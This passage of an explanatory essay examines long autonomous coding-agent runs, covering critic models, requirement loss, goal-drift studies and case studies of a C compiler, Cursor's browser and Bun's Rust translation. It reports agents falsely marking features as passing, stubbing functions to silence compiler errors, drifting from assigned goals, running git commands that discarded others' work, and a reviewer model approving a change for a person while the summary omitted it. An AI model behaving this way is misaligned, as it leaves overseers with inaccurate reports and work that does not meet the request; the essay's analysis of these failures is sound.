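| The agent, reminded while working | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 times | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 times |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 times if the harness rejects the attempt | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 times if the harness rejects the attempt |
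| A separate critic, after the agent finishes | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 times | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 times |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best form of self-checking did almost as well as the best critic but cost about 50% more. The critic had a clearer advantage on Terminal-Bench. In one task there, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a search pattern, tested it and marked the task as finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the internet address, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax fixed the fault after the critic found it, but left it in place when working without a critic.

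Zhang and colleagues also tested 18 visual and interactive tasks, including playable games, which are closer to Rajasekaran's builds. People compared each result with one made without the added checking, without knowing which was which. Results made with a critic won more comparisons than they lost, by a margin of 13 to 24 percentage points. The margin was 3 points for the best form of self-checking the team tried on these tasks.

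A cheap model was enough for the critic. It was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs far less per token than most of the models it checked. Because the critic was never the same model as the builder, the experiment can't separate the benefit of a fresh conversation from the benefit of a different model. It also included no Claude models, so it doesn't directly test Rajasekaran's arrangement, in which Claude checks Claude's work.

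The results only partly support hiding the builder's reasoning from critics. Critics that saw only the changes did better on the visual tasks than critics that also saw the record of the builder's work, but they did worse on Terminal-Bench.

Additional rounds of review raised average success on Terminal-Bench slightly, from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an experiment by Song in which a second round raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

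A separate reviewer doesn't always help, either. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a second model commented on solutions to programming problems before the first model revised them once. With one reviewer, 77% of the solutions passed, and with two, 75% did. Neither result was distinguishable from having no review. The paper suggests that a single reviewer may approve everything without checking or complain about trivia. Zhang's critic could run the program and report a specific input that broke it, which probably explains much of the difference.

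## How far the original specification survives

An evaluator tests software against criteria such as those in a sprint contract. A model usually writes those criteria from a specification, which another model may have expanded from a short request. An application can therefore pass every check and still lack something the user asked for.

Suppose the person who orders the invented chat application wants users to be able to restore a deleted conversation for 90 days. On its way to the finished product, the requirement might change like this:

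| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Request | "Users can restore a deleted conversation for 90 days" |
| Specification | "Deleted conversations go to a trash folder, and users can restore them from there" |
| Task list | "Restore button returns a conversation from the trash" |
| Test | Delete a conversation, open the trash, click Restore and check that the conversation is back |
| Code | A working trash folder, and a clean-up job that empties it every night |
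| Product | A user who deletes a conversation on Monday can't get it back on Tuesday |

The code satisfies the task list and passes the test, and an evaluator that didn't happen to wait overnight would approve the feature. Someone can notice the missing 90 days only by comparing the product, or at least the specification, with the original sentence.

### Fifty requirements

Survival is the share of the original requirements that hold in the final product under independent tests:

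survival = original requirements that pass / all original requirements

The tests are independent if somebody writes them from the user's request, without relying on the task list or the builder's own tests.

In an invented case, the request contains 50 requirements. The setup session lists 47 of them and adds 13 features of its own, which makes 60 entries. By the end of the run, 14 of the requirements have failed:

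| What went wrong | Example | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the requirement | Downloading all of one's data | 3 | 47 |
| The list reworded it | The 90 days disappeared | 2 | 45 |
| Unrequested features crowded it out | The budget ran out while the agent was polishing a theme editor, so it never built file attachments | 2 | 43 |
| The agent wrongly marked it as passing | The PDF export creates no file | 4 | 39 |
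| It worked, and a later session broke it | A new login page disabled password resets | 3 | 36 |

Of the 50 original requirements, 36 survive, or 72%. The task list shows 58 of 60 entries passing, or 97%, because those 58 include the 13 extras, the two reworded requirements and the seven that don't work. Each row loses less than a tenth of the requirements that reach it, but the losses add up to more than a quarter of the original 50.

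Each kind of loss needs its own check. Rerunning old tests can catch the three broken features but not the three that nobody listed, because those never had a test. An easy way to find omissions is to number the requirements in the request and label each task-list entry with the number of its requirement. A short script can then print any number that has no entry. The script would miss the reworded requirements, which somebody has to find by reading.

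The measure has weaknesses too. It gives every requirement equal weight, as the task list's progress count does, and it depends on how finely someone divides the request into requirements. "Users can log in" could be one requirement or five, so two survival figures are comparable only if the same person or rule divided the request in both cases.

### Thirty handovers

Now suppose the run has no permanent copy of the request, and each session learns the requirements only from the previous session's summary. If every summary keeps a given requirement with probability 0.99, the chance that it is still there after 30 handovers is

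0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About 37 of the 50 requirements would remain. After 250 handovers, about four would.

This is only an illustration. Real losses wouldn't be independent, since a summary is more likely to omit a vague requirement, or one nobody is working on, than the current task. A finished feature can also keep working after it has disappeared from every document, but a later agent might then remove it because there is no record that anyone wanted it.

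If the request is in a file that agents can't edit, the agent in session 250 reads the same words as the agent in session 1, and this kind of loss doesn't occur. The agents can still misread the file. For example, a user might write "archive old conversations" and mean compressing them. If the model takes it to mean hiding them, it will probably make the same mistake in every session, because the same model is reading the same sentence.

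Rereading a short specification takes up little of the context window. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) uses a 926-word specification, which fills less than 1% of a 200,000-token window. The paper also mentions a project called Attractor, whose specification of about 34,900 words would fill roughly a quarter of the same window. With a specification that long, most sessions might have to read only the relevant part, and an occasional session could compare the whole document with the product.

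### Old requirements under new work

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of the original specification survives a multi-day run. The closest evidence comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on building 36 programs in a total of 196 stages. One program is a tool for searching code. It starts with text searches in Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, make automatic corrections, and finally support Go, Rust and Java.

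As in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, the agent starts each stage from its own earlier code. It also gets the new specification, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. These check the new requirements and also repeat every test from earlier stages. GPT 5.5 did best overall:

| Tests passed at the end of a stage | Share of the 196 stages |
|---|---|
| New behaviour that the specification explicitly mentions or shows | 66.8% |
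| All new requirements, including unusual cases and errors | 28.1% |
| All new requirements and all earlier ones | 14.8% |

By these rates, GPT 5.5 met all the new requirements in 55 stages but failed at least one earlier requirement in 26 of them. No model got any program through all its stages without failing a test.

The 14.8% figure doesn't measure the share of requirements that survive, because a stage fails if even one test fails. A program could keep 95% of its requirements and still count as a failure. An old test can also fail because the agent never met the requirement in the first place.

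Orlanski and colleagues also found that the code became harder to extend. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last. Prompts that asked for clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline afterwards. Tangled code could plausibly explain why new work broke old features, but the study didn't test this.

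Other benchmarks measure how much of a written requirement reaches a finished program, but over shorter runs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AI agents that the strongest coding agent built from descriptions averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on unseen cases. Researchers can't tell from that score alone whether the missing requirements were lost in the plan, the tests or the code. They would have to keep every intermediate document and trace each requirement through it.

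### Checking against the goal

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) gives a small example of such a comparison. Grabowski's system keeps the user's goal in `TASK.md` and has a specification for each component of the program. He used it to build a game in which the player guesses a number from 1 to 100.

The first version passed 43 tests and all of the system's automatic checks. A reviewer model then checked each statement in the goal and found three gaps. No test would have failed if the game had stored data between runs, and none would have failed if it had used the network, although the goal ruled out both. The specification also left out two promised behaviours, including what the game prints if the input ends before the player guesses correctly.

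After a revision, the reviewer found a gap it had missed the first time. No test checked that the secret number varied between games, so a game whose answer was always 42 would have passed every test. The reviewer found no gaps on its third check, by which time there were 47 tests.

The gaps were mostly missing evidence, and the game may have behaved correctly. The reviewer was the same model that had written the specifications and the code, so it could have repeated its earlier misreadings. The "original" goal was partly a model's work, because a planning model had expanded Grabowski's six statements to 30 and he kept the longer version. Comparing the game with his six statements would have been a different test.

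*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a larger system that starts from a list of features a product claims to support. An agent tries these features as a customer would, reports what breaks and repairs it. A regression check then tests whether older features still work. Over more than 285 iterations on two products, the loop merged at least 1,094 changes with "zero regressions".

Roy defines that phrase to cover only faults that the loop's own regression check can detect. Every iteration runs a quick version of the check, which tries one scenario per platform, and the full version runs weekly. A feature outside those scenarios could break without changing the count. By default, the loop also pauses only after three consecutive iterations fail the check, and a decline in most other quality measures produces only a warning.

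One of Roy's examples shows why the loop needs more than unit tests. An agent built a service for trying trading strategies on past data, and all 38 unit tests passed. But nobody had started the service and sent it a job. When it ran, it accepted jobs and immediately failed them because the agent had never connected the data.

Roy's remedy is to have the builder write exact instructions for trying the feature. A fresh agent then follows them without seeing the code or the original task. Roy recommends the weakest available model for this second agent, since a stronger one might work around a missing step. The method should catch a service that doesn't run, but it is less likely to catch a misread requirement, because the builder's instructions would probably repeat the mistake.

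### Fourteen rounds of repairs to a specification

In Abenhaïm (2026), *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, most of the checking is done on the written specification. The project was a coding assistant with about 718,000 lines of code. Closing its panel used to stop the AI's reply, and Abenhaïm wanted the reply to continue so that a user could reopen the panel and keep watching.

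The agent wrote a specification covering 110 files. Over 14 rounds, new sessions compared it with the existing code, made about 85 corrections and extended it to 160 files. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code. Another 17 rounds of comparing that code with the specification led to 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two rounds in a row with no findings.

Rounds 10 to 14 each turned up three or four faults, but round 15 turned up ten. Anyone who stopped after round 14 because the work looked nearly finished would have missed those ten.

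Abenhaïm did not run the program until then. He saw no bugs in the first run or in about 30 later sessions. The work took three days, cost $2,430 and changed 189 files. This is a single case with no comparison, reported by the maker of the tool. The count of 85 corrections is partly an estimate because he couldn't recover the lists from five rounds.

The 31 rounds compared the specification with the old code, and later the new code with the specification, but none compared either with the original request. If the first draft had left out the stop button that Abenhaïm wanted for replies running in the background, later rounds could still have confirmed that the code was consistent with the specification. Abenhaïm knew what he had asked for and could try the result himself, but an unattended run needs a separate check against the original request.

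### When the code and the specification disagree

For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners who write specifications for coding agents. They also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 public code repositories. Practitioners reported two ways that code and specification stop matching.

Implementation drift occurs when the agent departs from the specification while building, whereas specification decay occurs when the code changes for a good reason and nobody updates the specification. Suppose the specified login expiry is 30 minutes but the code uses 60. The code needs fixing if the agent made a mistake, but the specification needs updating if the owner later decided on 60.

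Agarwal and colleagues point out that a check can detect a disagreement between the specification and the code without showing which is wrong. This is dangerous in an unattended run because the agent might change the specification to match faulty code, which makes the two consistent but erases the requirement. The git history may help if the commit that introduced the 60-minute figure gives a reason. Otherwise the agent should leave both the specification and the code unchanged and report the conflict.

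The repositories can't show how often specifications decay. Although 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit, some of them may still be accurate, and the count misses changes made before a file was moved. To measure decay, researchers would have to check whether the software's behaviour changed while the specification stayed the same, which Agarwal and colleagues didn't do.

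Decay could easily go unnoticed, because most practitioners who used existing tools read specifications only partially or left the reading to other agents, and nearly all relied mainly on tests that agents had written. By a model's estimate, 77.6% of the specifications also contained implementation detail. Most of these named particular classes, files or library versions, which can change even when the required behaviour doesn't.

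A companion paper, Grabowski (2026), *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes blocking any commit that lets code and specification diverge. Each component declares which others it uses, and a program compares the declarations with the code's actual imports. The paper includes a worked example but no experiment. Comparing imports would catch an undeclared connection between two components, but it could miss a login that lasts 60 minutes instead of the specified 30, because both versions can use the same imports. Catching that error would require a test of the expiry time.

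### Who may change the specification

People still need to be able to change the specification, because the first version is often wrong. Abenhaïm's specification needed about 85 corrections before the agent wrote any code. Agarwal and colleagues found that people's intentions also develop as they build, and some practitioners made a prototype first because they had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

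But an agent that may freely edit the specification could replace "restore for 90 days" with "restore until the next clean-up" and report complete success. Someone therefore has to decide which changes need approval. Grabowski's principle is that approval should depend on how much a change affects and how easily someone can undo it. During an agent run, his system works roughly like this:

| Change | Who accepts it |
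|---|---|
| Internal design notes | Nobody needs to |
| A new component, an added promise or different acceptance criteria | The program, if its automatic checks pass |
| Removing or rewording a promise that another component relies on | A person, or a reviewer model if the person has delegated this |
| A rule for the whole program | A person |

In the third row, any rewording counts as a possible change of meaning, because the program can't distinguish the two. When Grabowski had a model shorten one specification from 55 lines to 50, the system required approval, although he says nothing of substance had changed. This is irritating, but the caution is appropriate if rewording is one way requirements disappear.

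The second row lets an agent add features without asking, so the system does little to stop unrequested work from crowding out the requested work. The agent can also alter acceptance criteria, so the wording of a promise could stay the same while its test gets weaker. The system shows the person these changes afterwards, so they are at least easy to find.

Grabowski's agents can keep working while a major change awaits approval, but the affected components can't count as verified until a person accepts the change. If the person rejects it, the agent has to undo whatever it built on the change. In one unsupervised run, the reviewer model accepted a change on the person's behalf, and the closing summary omitted this. A later check found the decision in the log, and Grabowski has since corrected the summary.

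If the user drops two of the 50 requirements during the run, the agent shouldn't be penalized for leaving them out. The fairest approach is to report survival twice, once against the original request and once against the request with approved changes. The gap between the two figures would show how much the goal changed during the run, and the approval record would show who changed it.

### Where the goal is kept

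An agent that pursues one goal for 250 sessions has to read that goal from a file in each session, because nothing in the model carries it over. If someone changes "90 days" to "9 days" in the file overnight, the agent will build a nine-day limit in the next session just as carefully. It will notice the change only if the code, the tests or the git history contradict the file.

Within a session, the earlier conversation can also affect which goal a model follows. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated share portfolio. For 15 steps, the system prompt told them to maximise profit. The researchers then edited that prompt to require low emissions instead, but kept the conversation and didn't announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit,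 while the version of Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

For some models, then, the record of earlier actions outweighed the written goal. A context reset removes the conversation, so an altered file should have more influence on the next session. This helps if the change was a user's correction but is risky if it was an earlier agent's mistake.

The experiment builds on Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report*, which used the same kind of simulation to study goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. The agents received news articles and emails that pushed them towards a competing goal. All four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted to some extent. Prompting them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the competing one significantly reduced the drift.

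Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted this pressure almost completely over 30 steps. But several also drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal in this test. Later sessions of a coding run are in a similar position. If the harness passes on a short handover, they have less of their predecessor's reasoning to imitate, but they still inherit its code.

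Inherited code can influence an agent even when the instructions haven't changed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loaded into the system prompt, and added code comments opposing it. Over 12 tasks, some agents broke the rule increasingly often, especially when the comments appealed to security or privacy. The effect varied considerably between models and rules. In a long run, earlier agents write most of the comments, so a remark like "the 90-day limit is a privacy risk" could lead later agents to depart from the request file for many sessions. A harness can use a hash to prove that the file is unchanged, but this doesn't show whether the agents still follow it.

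Monperrus goes further, concluding from the role of the written goal that the specification is the lasting product and the code is disposable. Claude Code built a small coding agent from his 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. He checked both by hand and found that they met the specification. He leaves open whether this would work with much longer specifications.

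From the same goal, Grabowski got versions of his number game with two, three and four components and with 47, 130 and 229 tests. The reviewer could name no remaining gap in any of them, but the goal specified only what the game should do. In a larger product, users may also depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as the order in which conversations appear. Those requirements exist only in the code, so an agent that rebuilds the product from the specification could lose them while still meeting the specification.

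## What the reported multi-day runs produced

Companies have publicised many long runs but given details of only a few. The four below lasted between 30 hours and two weeks, and outsiders can inspect the code from three of them.

In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had built a chat application in 30 hours. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, presented a web browser that its agents had written in about a week. In February, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described the project mentioned at the start, a compiler for the C programming language that took nearly 2,000 sessions. In July, Jarred Sumner described how, in May, Claude had translated Bun, his widely used program for running JavaScript, into another programming language.

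| | Chat application | C compiler | Web browser | Bun translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 hours | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Agents and sessions | Not stated | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | About 2,000 agents at the peak | About 64 agents at the peak, in about 50 workflows |
| What carried state | Not stated | Git, lock files, progress files | Git, planners' task lists, copies of the web standards | The original code, a translation guide, git, lists of errors |
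| What people did | "Minimal oversight", without details | Built the tests and kept improving them | Wrote the instructions, then left the agents alone | One engineer watched the work and corrected the process |
| Cost | Not stated | Just under $20,000 | Not stated; one outside estimate is several million dollars | About $165,000 |
| What outsiders can inspect | Nothing | Code and git history | Code and git history | Code, git history and a released program |
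| Known shortcomings | Unknown | Slow output, borrowed parts, fragile to change | No JavaScript when demonstrated, very hard to maintain | 19 known regressions, since fixed |

### Three statements about 30 hours

Accounts of the chat application mix three separate statements. The first, on Anthropic's launch page, is about 30 hours of focus and doesn't mention a chat application.

The description of the application comes from press reports. Field (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, described an app similar to Slack or Teams, with about 11,000 lines of code "according to Anthropic". Field added that the model stopped only when it had completed the task. Nolan reported that the run had minimal oversight. Slashdot used the word "clone" in its headline, *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which suggests a much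 more complete product than Field described.

The third statement comes from a customer, an early user quoted on the launch page, who credits the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding" but doesn't describe any project. *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) repeats the quotation, and its headline presents the figure as a general ability. The customer may have had a 30-hour run of their own, but the quotation doesn't establish that.

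Anthropic's launch page has no code or logs from the run and doesn't describe the harness. The company released its Claude Agent SDK, the tools behind Claude Code, on the same day, but didn't say whether the run used them. Outsiders can't tell whether the model ran in one session or hundreds, or whether the application worked. The model stopped by itself, but that is weak evidence that the application worked, because agents often stop with required work missing.

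### How 16 agents shared one compiler

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, gives far more detail. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a compiler, written in the language Rust, that could build the Linux kernel. Sixteen agents worked at once, each in its own container with its own copy of the repository. No agent was in charge. To avoid doing the same work twice, they claimed tasks through lock files:

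1. The agent chooses a task and writes a small text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. It shares the file through git. If another agent has already claimed the task, git's synchronisation exposes the clash and the second agent has to choose a different one.
3. The agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes and shares its own.
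4. It deletes the lock file, and the harness starts a new session in a fresh container.

A new session can see from the locks what other agents are doing now, which a log of finished work can't show. Carlini also had the agents maintain detailed README files and progress files. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

If all 16 agents worked without a break for the two weeks, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. It cost about $10.

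Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to build open-source programs and added new tests when he saw Claude make a mistake. A full test run could take hours, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could recognise when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered everything. To save room in the context window, the tests printed only a few lines and put the rest in log files.

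Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one big task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, an established C compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

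### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code. It could build the databases SQLite, Redis and Postgres, and a version of Linux that boots on three kinds of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

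Carlini himself lists the weaknesses of Claude's compiler. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's in the demonstration. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for this code, above Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so it calls GCC for that part.

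Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automated checks to stop agents from committing code that broke existing behaviour. Agents still had to find changes that would pass the checks. He then tried hard to fix several of the remaining weaknesses but only partly succeeded, because features and repairs kept breaking other things. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

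### Why Cursor gave up locks

Cursor also tried locks and abandoned them. In its first design, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents with equal status claimed tasks in one shared file. They held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three.

Carlini ran nearly as many agents as Cursor, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the difference. His agents locked one task at a time, while Cursor's agents had to take turns with a single file, which is probably why Cursor's spent most of their time waiting. But Carlini doesn't report how many locks failed or were abandoned, so his system may have had some of the same trouble.

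Lin's team at Cursor replaced the lock by letting agents read the file freely and rejecting only updates based on an old version, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The team then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle started afresh, and Lin found that periodic fresh starts were still necessary to stop agents from drifting.

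This design let the team run far more agents. Lin told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that at the peak about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. He said most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners divided the work well. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not redirect it.

### Did the browser work?

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced three million lines of code and a rendering engine written from scratch, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Lin's post reports over one million lines, and neither account explains the difference.

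Two days after Lin's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the public code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness could leave the code incomplete for a while but eventually got it working again. He also published a newer version that fixed the build.

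These accounts can be reconciled. Lin told Willison that he had deliberately allowed small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would slow all the agents down. He said the errors usually disappeared after a few commits. But with thousands of commits an hour, agents could add errors as fast as others removed them, so the project might almost never compile even though each error was short-lived. At that pace, 100 commits might also cover only a few minutes. The check by embedding-shapes shows that Cursor published code nobody could run and didn't point to a version that worked, but it doesn't prove that the browser had never worked.

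A newer version worked to some extent. In the interview, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and Willison found the pages usable but a little slow. JavaScript was off because an agent had put the unfinished JavaScript engine behind a switch.

The phrase "from scratch" caused a separate dispute. A commenter, nindalf, pointed out that the browser depended on `html5ever` and `cssparser`, which come from the browser engine Servo, and on `rquickjs`, which provides an existing JavaScript engine. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, agreed that the agents could have written some of these parts and said he had begun to remove them. But he denied that the agents had only combined other people's code, saying they were also writing a JavaScript engine, most of the page layout code and the code that draws text. He suggested allowing any dependency that other major browsers also use.

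By that standard, Servo's parts would presumably still be hard to defend in a browser described as built "from scratch". Lin told Willison that the parts got in because he had never specified how much the agents should write themselves, so they chose. The agents' instructions did not include the "from scratch" requirement from Cursor's announcement in any usable form. One agent added the outside JavaScript engine rather than wait for other agents to finish the project's own, and planned for someone to remove the substitute later.

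Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer posting as polyglotfacto, saw a more serious problem than borrowed code in the loop that decides when the browser redraws a page. According to the code's comments, the web standard treats redrawing differently from ordinary tasks. Terzian said the standard defines it as an ordinary task, so certain waiting jobs must run after it. The agents had the standards in their repository and cited them in the code, but apparently misread this one. He argued that people must design the architecture and review the agents' work, and that a judge agent can't replace a human reviewer.

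Other outside evidence suggests the design was poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. Using its own model, the company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The company sells the tool that produced the score, and it didn't test whether the browser displays pages correctly.

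Software Improvement Group also repeats an estimate that building the browser used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, worth several million dollars. That may be too high. A screen in Willison's interview shows a later run with about 120 active agents and planners that had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion in a week. But Lin wrote of "trillions", so the true figure could lie anywhere in between.

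Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that it displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The projects aren't directly comparable, because this one was much smaller and a person directed the agent throughout, but it makes a million lines seem like less of an achievement in itself.

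### Translating Bun

Bun was already a working program when Sumner translated it from Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory. Zig leaves much of that work to the programmer, while the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner wanted the Rust version to follow Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, as closely as possible. He isn't a neutral observer, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

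Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md`, and a second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would free the same memory twice, although the code compiled cleanly.

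The agents all shared one folder, and about two minutes into the full translation they began interfering with one another's work. One ran a git command that set aside uncommitted work, and another ran one that discarded such work. Sumner banned every git command except committing specific files, then divided the work among four folders with 16 agents each.

The first complete translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it compiled. The agents then worked through the compiler's errors. Bun's own account counts about 16,000, while The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600, probably because of a missing zero. At first, some agents replaced faulty functions with stubs to get rid of the errors. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within hours the agents stopped using stubs this way.

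Finally, the agents worked through the failing tests, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation only when every test passed on all platforms, after confirming that agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

A compiler's error list and a list of failing tests are unusually good task lists for a long run. The agent doesn't write them, so it can't exaggerate its progress in them, and the harness can regenerate them at any time. A new session therefore doesn't need a note about which files are finished, but it still needs `PORTING.md`, because compiler errors and test failures don't show why the team chose one translation over another.

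Bun lists 19 known regressions from the translation that the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the original program reserved space for filenames in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had written 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that somebody should put in the real value later. Two reviewers and more than a million checks failed to catch it. With the smaller value, the program could store about 270,000 filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

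Even so, the result is the only one of the four known to be in everyday use. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release, which supports the claim.

### What told the agents they were wrong

The compiler and the Bun translation have the clearest evidence of success, and both projects had a reliable way to check the work before the first agent started. Carlini had existing compiler tests and GCC. Sumner could compare the Rust version with the original program and run Bun's test suite on it unchanged, because the tests were written in neither Rust nor the original language. The six-hour game maker and the 70-iteration shooter had no such checks, so they depended on agents to judge whether the features worked.

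An agent that misunderstands C can build its mistake into its own tests, but it can't change how GCC behaves. GCC is especially useful because it can compile almost any C program the agent gives it, including ones nobody thought to test. A test suite covers only the cases written into it, which is how the placeholder in Bun survived.

The agents building the browser had less reliable guides. Lin gave them the written web standards and had them compare screenshots with reference images. But agents have to interpret a standard, and a page can look right in a screenshot even when the loop that redraws it is wrong. Another Cursor project fits the pattern better. Over three weeks, agents moved Cursor's editor from the web framework Solid to React. The new version passed the existing automated checks, although Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

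Four cases aren't enough to prove that the checks made the difference. The Bun translation also used the newest model and had the closest supervision, either of which could have mattered as much.

Existing references also limit what such runs can build, because they are much more useful for copying or translating software than for inventing it. They can pass on old mistakes as well. The agents that translated Bun copied an error in which the program reached one place past the end of a list. The reported costs leave out the work that went into the references. Sumner's $165,000 for the translation does not include the cost of the 60,000 tests that made him confident enough to merge it.

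### Do long runs only look reliable?

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Jason Gorman (2026), who trains programmers, argues that long unattended runs look successful because nobody notices the failures. He calls this "silent failing", in which an agent gets something wrong, reports success and builds on the mistake, so the errors multiply. He says mutation testing usually exposes the problem. This technique makes small deliberate changes to the code, and if the tests still pass, they are too weak to catch real faults. He also suspects that some people guide their agents more than they realise.

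The evidence on premature completion supports much of Gorman's argument. His examples are Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler, which he says "didn't work", but they fit the argument less well than he suggests.

The compiler worked, at least on a demanding list of programs that included the Linux kernel. Carlini acknowledges that it wasn't reliable enough to replace GCC. Much like Gorman, he warns that people easily see tests pass and assume an autonomous system has finished. Existing tests and real programs exposed most of the compiler's known failures.

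The browser is a better example for Gorman, but its most embarrassing failure was not silent, since the compiler printed 34 errors for anyone who tried to build the code. Cursor's announcement didn't mention them, which is a fault in the company's reporting. The redrawing-loop mistake that Terzian criticized is much closer to what Gorman means, because finding it took someone who knew the standard well.

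People outside Anthropic can't test his suspicion for the chat application, because they can't open it to check whether even basic features, such as the Send button, work.

Bun is the hardest case for Gorman's argument, and he doesn't discuss it. Its 19 regressions include silent failures, but they didn't accumulate enough to make the program useless. People could find and repair them, and the program went into wide use. Gorman could fairly answer that this wasn't an autonomous run. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions, and without him the stubs might have stayed. Carlini intervened less directly, but he kept building new tests in response to what he saw.

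These four cases are consistent with Gorman's narrower claim that nobody has independently confirmed a *reliable* multi-day run without human help, since the two strongest results depended on a person who noticed when the process was going wrong. His prediction that nobody will ever manage it with this kind of technology is much harder to defend, given how successive models did on Carlini's compiler project. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux.
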